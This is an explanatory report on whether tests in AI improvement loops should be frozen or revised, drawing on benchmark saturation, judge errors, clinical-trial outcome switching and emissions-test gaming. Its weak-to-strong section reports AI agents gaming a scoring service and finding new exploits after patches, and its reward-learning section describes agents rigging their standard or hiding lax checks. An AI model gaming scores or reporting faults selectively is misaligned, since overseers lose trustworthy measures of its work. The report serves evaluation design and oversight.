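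The old test therefore ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly understated what they could do. Understating ability is a much smaller problem for a promotion rule than for a company deciding whether a model has become dangerous. The faulty problems also made models look further from the test's maximum score than they were. With 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems faulty, a perfect mathematician might have scored only 62%, so a model at 35% was already more than halfway to the real maximum.

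Version 2 saturated within three months. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. 量子位 reports that Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI now calls Tier 4 saturated. The top score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. By mid-November 2026, Epoch AI had listed no revision after version 2.

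Leakage seems to have played little part, at least in the first version. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce. On the lower tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few problems, only a large leak would have been detectable.

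Saturation has also changed what people want to measure. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model must produce a proof or disproof that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

This new test serves a different purpose from the old one, because it uses mathematics problems that nobody has solved instead of problems whose authors already knew the answers. Epoch AI expects solutions to leak into training data eventually, and plans to compare models only on the problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

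### Errors that favour one system over another

The argument for freezing a test assumes that the test's errors affect both versions about equally. The FrontierMath rankings fit that assumption, but the findings of a study of another mathematics benchmark do not.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They edited 647 problems and marked 247 as unsuitable for automatic scoring, some because a necessary picture was missing and others because they asked for a proof. In one case, GPT-5 replied that it could not see the figure, and the AI judge scored the reply as wrong.

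The researchers then scored five models on the 4,181 remaining problems twice, once with the benchmark's original AI judge, Omni-Judge, and once with the newer GPT-5 mini. Switching to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The judges disagreed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about four points higher.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. They set aside 14 caused by faulty problems or reference answers, and found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it could not determine whether two expressions were equal. The sample contained only disagreements, so that figure does not measure how often Omni-Judge is wrong overall.

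An owner looking only at Omni-Judge's scores might think the models had stopped improving, when in fact the judge had stopped recognising correct answers. In a loop, such a judge would give higher scores to candidates that write answers in the form it can match.

### People revise their criteria while grading

Shreya Shankar and colleagues described another difficulty, which they called criteria drift, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's output. Grading the outputs changed the criteria the participants were using to grade them. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted existing criteria.

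Drift should be rare when grading an invoice amount, but it is likely when grading the letters disputing wrong charges. A clerk might start by grading letters for accuracy and politeness, then read one that is accurate and polite but three pages long, and decide that length matters too. The later grades then follow a different standard from the earlier ones, even though nobody has formally amended the test.

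A study of nine people can show that drift happens, but not how common it is or whether the later criteria are better. OpenAI's two coding audits are a parallel on a larger scale. In February, both main categories of fault involved tests that reject correct work. By July, the list also included misleading instructions and tests that accept incomplete work. The auditors may have learned what to look for, or SWE-bench Pro may have had different faults. The two audits examined different tasks, so their results can't separate these explanations.

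To measure drift in the grading criteria, an owner could have the clerk grade 100 letters, then regrade the first 20 and the last 20, mixed together, without seeing the old grades. If the clerk changes many more of the early grades than the late ones, the criteria have changed. The owner could repeat this on trial letters until the grades stop changing much, then freeze the criteria before round 1. This would not help with mistakes that only later versions of the program make, because no trial letter would contain them.

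### What carries over to a private test

Leakage is the least likely of these problems to affect the invoice company, because its invoices were never public. SWE-bench leaked because its tasks came from open-source projects whose code and release notes were already online. A private test built from public material has the same risk, which can grow if the owner switches to a newer language model during a run.

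The problem of errors applies much more directly to private tests. Three engineers reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task and still let through at least 82 faulty ones. A private test usually has fewer readers and no outsiders to report its faults.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as the program improves. Suppose the key is wrong for ten of the 200 invoices, so that a correct reading of those ten always fails. When the program gets 140 right, those ten make up one-sixth of its 60 failures. At 180 they make up half, and at 190 they are the only failures left. The proposer can then raise the score only by matching wrong answers. An early audit of failures will therefore find a smaller share of faulty items than a late one, even if the test has not changed, which is one reason to schedule a second audit well into a long run.

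A fixed test in an improvement loop also saturates, as public benchmarks do, but how long they lasted doesn't show when it will. FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted 14 months against models from the whole AI industry. A loop may run hundreds of experiments in two days, but they all modify one system, often with small gains. Neither the months a benchmark lasted nor the number of models tested on it can be converted into a number of rounds. The company can instead check whether its test leaves enough room above the incumbent's score for another promotion. If ten answers in the key are wrong, that room runs out when the incumbent is at 186 correct answers rather than 196.

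Whether the purpose changes depends on how long the run lasts and what the owner does with the result. A weekend of training experiments will probably end before anyone wants a different measure, while a program that handles invoices for two years will have to process new currencies, layouts and rules.

The benchmark histories are therefore strong evidence against keeping one test for years, but weak evidence against freezing one during a run that lasts days or weeks. They are not strong evidence for frequent revision either, because SWE-bench Pro introduced new errors that took another audit to find.

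They also don't show how quickly a proposer would game a test that it could help change, because the models being scored had no part in revising these benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from the loops. Ganesan's proposers usually gamed a lenient scorer within one iteration, and Double Ratchet's writing agent exploited criteria that its loop was revising. Neither experiment compared a frozen test with a changeable one over the same run.

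### An experiment that would compare them

Researchers could run the same loop with a frozen test and with a test that changes under a stated amendment rule, to see which test fails first. Both versions of the loop would start with the same program, proposer, test items and budget. Each would need several runs because results vary by chance.

Every 50 rounds, an outside team would compare the current version with the one from 50 rounds earlier on a large audit set, and keep the results secret until the end. It would also score a random sample of rejected candidates. If the test's score rises over several checks while the audit result does not, the loop is gaming or overfitting the test. If the audit shows that some rejected candidates were real improvements the test could not detect, the test has lost its power to discriminate. Without the rejected candidates, the team could not tell whether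 progress had stalled because the test no longer detected improvements or because the proposer no longer produced them.

The audit set would have to be large. If two versions disagree on 10% of items, it would need about 7,800 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. Forest-cover classification would be an easy place to start, because Sun and colleagues already had 50,000 labelled examples for checking promotions. The researchers could plant known errors in the answer key and change the mix of examples halfway through, so that they would know when each fault began.

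To separate the causes, the team would score each version in four ways:

| Items | Answers and criteria | What a gap from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | (starting point) |
| Original | Corrected | Errors in the items |
| New, of the same kind | Corrected | Leakage or overfitting |
| New, from current work | Current | A changed task or purpose |

Saturation would appear as scores near the maximum in the second row, where errors no longer hide the ceiling. If the frozen tests fail first across several kinds of task, owners of long runs would have good reason to revise their tests during the run. If the changeable tests fail first, owners would do better to freeze the test, stop the run when the test no longer measures progress, and start again with a new test.

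## Can a revision be trusted when results prompted it?

People find most faults in a test by looking at results. The invoice company's engineer noticed the misplaced decimal points while reading a program's output, and OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that one of its models could not solve reliably. An owner who refused every revision prompted by results would leave most of the faults unfixed. But anyone who reads the results also learns which repairs would raise which scores.

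That knowledge can affect which items people inspect, what they decide is wrong with them, and when they want the change to take effect.

### One-sided correction

A hypothetical test has 100 tasks. Eighty have sound checks, ten have checks that reject right answers, and ten have checks that accept anything. A system that actually solves 60% of each group passes 48 of the tasks with sound checks, none with over-strict checks, and all ten with lax checks, for a score of 58.

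Its owners read the failures, find the ten over-strict checks and repair them. The system solves six of those tasks, so its score rises to 64. Nobody looks at the ten lax checks, because the system passed them all. Repairing the lax checks too would remove four undeserved passes.

| Tasks repaired | Sound checks | Over-strict checks | Lax checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 0 | 10 | 58 |
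| Only those the system failed | 48 | 6 | 10 | 64 |
| Both kinds | 48 | 6 | 6 | 60 |

The half-repaired test is less accurate than the original, four points too high instead of two points too low. An approver who checked the ten corrections one by one would have had no reason to reject any of them.

The extra points would do little harm to a promotion rule if every version gained them equally, but some versions may gain more than others. People tend to notice an over-strict check when it rejects an answer that looks right. In this example, that exposes six of the ten over-strict checks, and the other four stay broken because the system got those tasks wrong anyway. The system still scores 64, but a rival that also solves 60% of tasks, and overlaps with the system only as much as chance predicts, would average 48 + 3.6 + 10 = 61.6. The repair has given the audited system a lead of 2.4 points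 over an equally good one. A candidate that differs from the incumbent by one edit would lose less, because it solves nearly the same tasks.

An audit therefore has to sample passes as well as failures, and a small sample may not be enough. Of the system's 58 passes, four are wrong answers that a lax check let through. If the owners checked one random pass for each of the six reported failures, a rule the invoice company might use, they would have only a 36% chance of finding at least one of the four. Checking 20 passes would raise that chance to 83%, and checking 30 would raise it to 95%.

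An easier method is to give every check a deliberately wrong answer. All ten lax checks would accept it, so the owners would find them without reading any of the system's output. This works less well for a check that misses only one kind of mistake. The invoice script that ignored decimal points, for example, would have rejected most wrong amounts.

The owners can also estimate the true score without repairing anything. If they review a random half of the passes and a random half of the failures, they will find on average two false passes and three false failures. Doubling those counts gives an estimated score of 58 − 4 + 6 = 60. But the lax checks will keep rewarding bad candidates until somebody fixes them.

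### Steering the standard of judgment

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a formal account of the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study an agent that tries to maximise its reward while still learning what the reward is for. A proposer whose test is being revised is in a similar position.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

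Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her in order to be judged by the easier standard, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 1. But asking the father would have earned one point more by either standard, 10 instead of 9 if banking is right and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is.

The definitions make this precise. Let h be the full history of what the agent did and saw, R a possible reward function, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process settles on R after that history. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function

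Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy, from every point in the run. If the agent can shift it by acting differently, the process is *riggable*.

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger condition. The state of the world, μ, determines the reward function (or the odds of each one), and the history matters only as evidence about that state:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

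If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them just reveals an answer that was already settled.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, as long as the model allows a large enough set of possible worlds.

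Their chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it earns a reward if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it swaps, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will always swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

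The same thing could happen with two clerks, one strict and one lenient. Suppose half of an engineer's edits are weak, and before writing each edit the engineer decides which clerk will grade it if it is weak, with the other grading it if it is good. Each clerk grades half of the edits whether the weak ones go to the strict clerk or the lenient one, so the average standard stays the same. An owner who checked only the average would not notice that the lenient clerk was grading all the weak edits.

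Riggable processes can also make an agent avoid information. In a simulation on a small grid, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. As long as it asked neither, its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the correct standard. The equivalent in an improvement loop is a proposer that finds a lax check and never reports it.

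### Which amendment rules are riggable

Suppose the owners of the 100-task test correct every genuine fault that the proposer reports. The system's score stays at 58 if the proposer reports nothing, rises to 60 if it reports every fault, and rises to 64 if it reports only the over-strict checks. The amendment rule is riggable because the test depends on the proposer's policy, even though the owners make every decision. Checking the reports more carefully would not help, because every report is true.

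A random audit removes the proposer's influence over which faults are corrected. If the owners draw the tasks themselves and correct every fault their clerks find, the corrections depend only on the tasks and the draw. If the owners also act on the proposer's reports, some of that influence returns, because the proposer then determines which faults outside the sample they learn about.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", though they leave open whether some "almost unriggable" compromise exists. Any amendment rule that people would want to use is probably riggable too. The practical question for the owner of a loop is how much a proposer could gain by rigging the rule.

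They also describe a way to make any such process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't change that reward. If somebody will write the reward an hour from now, the agent can tamper with the envelope and write its own. But tampering is useless if the instruction refers to what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on.

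The owners settled the test for candidate 88 before that candidate existed, so nothing about the candidate can change its test. Some constitutions similarly require a delay before a change takes effect. But this protects only one candidate's test at a time. A proposer that gains from high scores over the whole run could still influence the test for candidate 120.

The envelope that the agent never influenced suggests asking of any amendment whether we would have made it if candidate 88 had never been submitted. A yes is close to the definition of a legitimate amendment, but nobody can observe the answer directly. An owner could approximate it by having a second team audit the test without seeing any candidate's results, then comparing that team's list of faults with the original list.

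The theory assumes an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and plans around them. A language model that edits invoice software may do neither. But if the loop also rewrites the proposer, selection could produce the same behaviour, because a proposer that happens to report only over-strict checks will score higher.

### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

Medicine has unusually good records of what people do when they can revise a measure after seeing results. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, which are the measurements they will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within a year. The most important ones are called primary outcomes.

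*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes reported in every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 with those on record before the trial began. It followed CONSORT, a reporting guideline that lists all five journals as endorsers. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes during a trial if they declare the change and give reasons, so *COMPare* counted any declared change as correct reporting.

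Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 outcomes that the authors had added without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Authors declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added.

Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's reasons, so these counts do not show that researchers were trying to make their treatments look better. The sample also covers only prestigious journals. The team cites a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined the effect of such switches. In those studies, the switches favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials.

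The project sent a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |

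The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". *JAMA* objected that the letters repeated themselves and gave too little detail about specific outcomes. The researchers rewrote their later letters in response, but *JAMA* published none of those either. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their trial reports added undeclared new outcomes, about three per report in the *New England Journal* and four in *JAMA*. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial.

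The editors of *Annals* made the best argument for revising a measure after the fact. In their experience, planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong", and planning in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT accepts this but calls for authors to disclose the change, so that readers can decide how far to trust an outcome chosen late.

Goldacre and colleagues followed the rule. At the end of the project they added two measures that were not in their original plan, and said so. They also published their data sheets, and feedback identified two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, an error rate of 0.26%. In both cases, the project had marked an outcome as missing when the paper did report it. The figure may understate the project's errors, because the criticised authors and editors had good reason to look for such mistakes but little reason to report discrepancies that the project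 had overlooked.

The journals were independent of the trials, but they still let most of the discrepancies through. The researchers took one to seven hours to check each trial. Only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, and one had three different sets of planned outcomes on record. Changes should be easier to check in an improvement loop, because software can compare two versions of a test file in seconds, though the comparison won't show whether the change log gives the real reason for a revision.

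### The emissions test that rewarded bad readings

In the cases so far, people might want to change a test to look better. But when the European Union changed its test for cars' carbon dioxide emissions, manufacturers had a reason to look worse.

The old laboratory test, the NEDC, dated from the 1970s. By 2017, the gap between its results and emissions on the road had reached almost 40%. The EU began to replace it that year with a more realistic test, the WLTP, which gives higher readings for the same car. Regulators therefore had to convert the emission targets. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain how. Leaving aside adjustments for vehicle weight, each manufacturer's target for 2021 to 2024 was

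old target × (average WLTP emissions in 2020 / average NEDC emissions in 2020)

A manufacturer could loosen its future targets by producing high WLTP readings and low NEDC readings in 2020. High WLTP readings did not count against it that year, because regulators still used the older NEDC test to decide whether it had met its 2020 target. The 2025 and 2030 targets were to be percentage cuts from the 2021 level, so inflating that level would have loosened them too.

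Anybody who read the rules closely could see the problem. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* calls it an unintentional but "huge incentive", and refers to the institute's October 2017 paper on the subject. Manufacturers did have one reason not to inflate their readings. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, pointed out that higher official emissions mean higher taxes on a car, so if only one company inflated its readings, its customers would be at a disadvantage.

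In July 2018, the group released internal Commission documents on the first results. According to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, the Joint Research Centre had examined 114 data sets. Under both tests, manufacturers declare an official value and the authorities check it against a measurement. Declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, while declared NEDC values were typically about 4% lower. The Centre also saw "some evidence" that manufacturers had set up their cars differently for the two tests. According to Transport & Environment, the methods were switching off the system that stops the engine when the car is stationary, starting with a depleted battery, and adjusting the gear shifts. The manufacturers denied any trickery.

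Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives an example. A car that emits 100 grams per kilometre in a proper test might measure 105 after such adjustments, and the manufacturer might then declare about 110. A 15% cut from 110 gives 93.5, which is only 6.5% below the car's true emissions.

The European Commission changed the rules in December 2018, before the year whose data would set the baseline. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) requires any technology that affects emissions and is meant to work during a test to be running in both tests. Automatic cars must use the same driving mode in both, and the correction for battery charge always applies. For existing models still on the market in 2020, manufacturers had to show that their earlier tests had met these conditions, repeat the test, or correct the result.

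The regulation also made manufacturers report measured as well as declared values for every car registered in 2020. A 2019 law then based the 2025 and 2030 targets on the measured values, but kept the declared ones for 2021 to 2024.

Suarez and colleagues later compared declared and measured emissions, using data on 11.4 million cars. Declared emissions were on average 4.8% higher. The ratio of WLTP to NEDC emissions was 1.211 with declared values and 1.157 with measured ones. The measured values led to a 2025 target of 93.6 grams per kilometre. The declared values would have led to a target of about 98 grams, reducing the 15% cut to about 11%.

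Some of that 4.8% has an innocent explanation. Manufacturers leave a margin so that production cars do not fail later checks, and the rules forbid them to declare less than they measured, so the average was bound to be above zero. But the gap was no smaller in 2020 than in the 2018 data, as one would expect if some manufacturers were responding to the incentive that the 2021 to 2024 formula had left in place.

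The Commission's revision deserved trust even though results prompted it, because the change made the rule stricter for the companies that could have gained and came before the decisive measurements.

An improvement loop can create the same incentive. Suppose the invoice company requires the next candidate to beat the incumbent by five points on a new test. An engineer who wants the candidate promoted gains if the incumbent does badly, perhaps because somebody ran it with a shorter time limit. The company should run both versions with the same settings and have someone with no stake in the promotion run the incumbent.

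### Agents that gamed a weak-to-strong experiment

The study closest to an AI improvement loop is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

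The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A method that leaves the student no better than its teacher gets 0, and one that matches training on correct labels gets 1.

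Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% of it within five days. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which returned a score. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues say the test set in effect became a validation set. The 97% is therefore weaker evidence than the results on tasks that played no part in the search.

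Those results were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, within the noise. They suspect they elicited the larger model's judgments too crudely, and they tried only one method.

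The agents also gamed the scoring. Some exploited patterns in the data that were unrelated to the problem, and some exploited the scoring service itself. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping the number of submissions helped only at very tight limits, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

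Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat task because it was the hardest to game, and they advise others to test agents' ideas on entirely separate datasets. A harder test set for the same task is not enough, because some shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on harder test sets. Anthropic adds that people should inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

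Results prompted the patches, and nobody could have written them beforehand because nobody had foreseen the faults. They are less suspect than most revisions prompted by results because they made high scores harder to get. But they could fix only the exploits that somebody had noticed.

The agents had no say in changing the tests, so the study can't show what they would have proposed. But they did find faults the designers had missed. An owner would value that skill in an auditor, provided the agent reported the faults instead of exploiting them.

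### What each safeguard would have caught

Test owners have four main safeguards against a biased revision. They can keep those who propose revisions from knowing which candidate would benefit, audit passes as well as failures, apply each revision only to later candidates, and require outside approval.

| Case | Blind proposers | Symmetric audit | Later candidates only | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
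| Repairing only failed tasks | No | Yes | No | Only if the approver asks how people chose the tasks |
| Undeclared changes to trial outcomes | Yes, if they settle changes before unblinding | Yes, by comparing all planned and reported outcomes | Yes | Mostly missed by the journals |
| Inflated emissions readings | No, because every manufacturer could gain | Yes, by comparing both tests and both kinds of value | No | Yes, once scientists had the data |
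| Agents gaming the scorer | No | Yes, if reviewers inspect the methods behind high scores | No | Partly |

Blinding helps keep people from picking a measure because it favours them, and the rules for amending trials already rely on it. But it does nothing when everyone with a stake wants the same change. An AI proposer is also hard to blind, for the same reason that an engineer who wrote the edits is.

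Delaying an amendment stops it from rescuing a failed candidate. Delay would not have helped with the emissions test, where manufacturers knew years ahead that the 2020 readings would affect later targets. It also leaves a bad result in place when a fault in the test has let it through. Wen and colleagues avoided this by disqualifying the gamed entries. Removing an entry that never did the task enforces the existing test, so it need not wait for an amendment.

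How far outside approval can be trusted depends on what the approvers look at and what they have to lose. The journal editors had no part in the trials, but the letters criticised their editing. The Commission had scientists who compared the measurements themselves. In the one-sided repair, even a diligent and independent approver who judged each correction separately would miss the bias, because it lies in the corrections that nobody proposed.

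Symmetric audits are the only safeguard that could have caught all four problems. Four cases are too few to rank the safeguards in general, and all four could be checked against a right answer, a written plan or a measurement. A redefinition, such as adding late fees to "amount due", can't be checked this way, so the owner has to rely on approval and delay.

### An experiment with planted faults

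None of this evidence shows whether an AI proposer can be allowed to suggest amendments. Researchers could find out by planting faults in a test and seeing which ones the proposer reports.

A team could start with a large set of development tasks whose right answers they know, and give 80 of them checks that reject right answers and another 80 checks that accept wrong ones. This would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the proposer reports 80% of one kind of faulty check and 60% of the other. They would need several runs, because an agent that spots one fault may then find others like it.

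The runs would vary two conditions independently. In half of them, approved corrections would affect the proposer's own later scores, and in the other half they would affect only an unrelated project's scores. Within each group, the proposer would see a log of only failures in half the runs and a log with equal numbers of passes and failures in the rest.

This design would separate two explanations for one-sided reports. If the proposer underreports lax checks only when it sees nothing but failures, the cause is its limited view, and the owner can fix that by showing it passes too. If it underreports them only when its own score is at stake, the owner should use its reports to find over-strict checks and look for lax ones some other way.

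The researchers would also count reports of faults that do not exist, and pass them to human approvers along with the real ones. A few false reports would do little harm if the approvers caught them. If the approvers accepted many, the proposer would have a way to loosen its own test.

Finally, each loop would run to the end, alongside control runs in which the proposer could not report anything. The researchers would compare the final programs on a separate audit set. Allowing suggestions would be worthwhile if the programs improved more than in the control runs and the test scores stayed at least as close to the audit results as they did in those runs. If the test scores rose but the audit results did not, the owner should stop allowing suggestions.

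An agent might suspect that the faults were planted and behave better than usual. The researchers could guard against this by adding runs on a real test with natural faults that an outside team had found but not published. The findings would apply only to the models used in the experiment, so an owner who switches the proposer to a newer model should repeat at least a small version of it.

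## Can scores be compared across a revision?

After a test changes, a loop can still decide whether to promote a candidate by running it and the incumbent on the new test. Measuring progress since round 1 is harder if the only scores from that round come from the old test. A revision can also change how hard it is to meet a fixed threshold. If the invoice company has promised to release its program once it scores 80%, a new set of invoices may make that score easier or harder to reach.

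### METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, revised a widely watched test in January 2026 and published scores from both versions. The test estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15, updated 53 and left 102 unchanged. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts that a model could exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human completion times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

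METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Some of the others were no longer available, some (such as GPT-2) would have needed major changes to the surrounding tools, and some had been too weak when they came out to affect the trend. It lists both figures for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
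| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although none of the models had changed. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls the much faster estimated progress the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI, but part of that speedup came from the change in tasks.

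The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. That is only partly reassuring, because METR had to reuse the old scores for the three earliest models. METR also notes that the new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals allow for a completely different set of tasks, and the two versions share many tasks.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two effects, it ran some models on the same tasks under both programs. For three models, it reports all four combinations (horizons in minutes):

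| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes and that most come from the tasks and from chance variation between runs. On the new tasks, the software made almost no difference. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 under Inspect. So software and chance alone can move one system's score by a third. An owner who replaces items and software together needs to run a few versions on all four combinations of old and new items and software to separate the causes.

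METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better and accepts that the set measures something slightly different. No single multiplier can make the old and new scores comparable, because it would have to be 0.42 for one version of GPT-4 and 1.55 for GPT-5.

The new version did not last long either, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called it nearly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. A test of this kind of judgment may measure a different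 ability from a test of writing working code. If so, scores on one can't be converted into scores on the other.

### A correction that needed no new runs

In March 2026, METR changed its scores again without touching a task. For each model, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR explains that its software had wrongly penalized steep curves. This made every curve too flat, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

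Such a mistake is easy to repair if the owner has kept the raw results. METR could recalculate every score from stored passes and failures, including scores for models that no longer run.

The choice of tasks matters more than the formula. METR calls it the most important source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because of a few optimisation tasks at which it excelled. The horizons of most other models changed by only 5–10%.

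Growth rates seem to change less than the scores themselves when only the analysis is revised. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a large systematic error could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. By comparison, METR's new tasks had cut the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

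### Equating an old test with a new one

Exam boards write new questions every year but want a given mark to mean the same thing each year. They convert marks from one paper to another using a procedure called equating, which requires the two papers to share test-takers or questions.

In a loop, retained versions of the system can be the common test-takers. Suppose the invoice company has kept three, which score 40, 50 and 60 on the old test and 30, 45 and 60 on the new one. The usual linear formula matches the averages and the spreads:

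y = m_new + (s_new / s_old) × (x − m_old)

Here x is a score on the old test, y is its equivalent on the new test, m is the average and s is the standard deviation. The old test has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the new test has an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. A threshold of 56 on the old test therefore becomes 45 + 1.5 × 6 = 54 on the new one.

A required lead is a difference between two scores, so the averages cancel and only the slope is needed to convert it. With a slope of 1.5, a required lead of four points over the incumbent becomes six. This preserves the size of the required improvement but not the rate of false promotions, which depends on how many items the new test has and how often the candidate and the incumbent get different results on them.

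An ordinary regression line would make the bar too lenient. Regression predicts the average new score of systems that scored 56, and that average moves towards the middle whenever the two tests rank some systems differently. With a correlation of 0.8 and the same averages and spreads, the bar would fall to 52.2. Converting 52.2 back by regression would give 53.8 rather than 56, so the bar would drop a little with every conversion.

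We can estimate an old version's score on the new test from the items the two tests share, even if that version can no longer run. Suppose 50 of the 200 invoices in the new test also appeared in the old one. The retired version got 60% of those 50 right. The current version gets 70% of them right and scores 65% on the whole new test. If its ten-point lead holds across the whole new test, the retired version would have scored about 55%.

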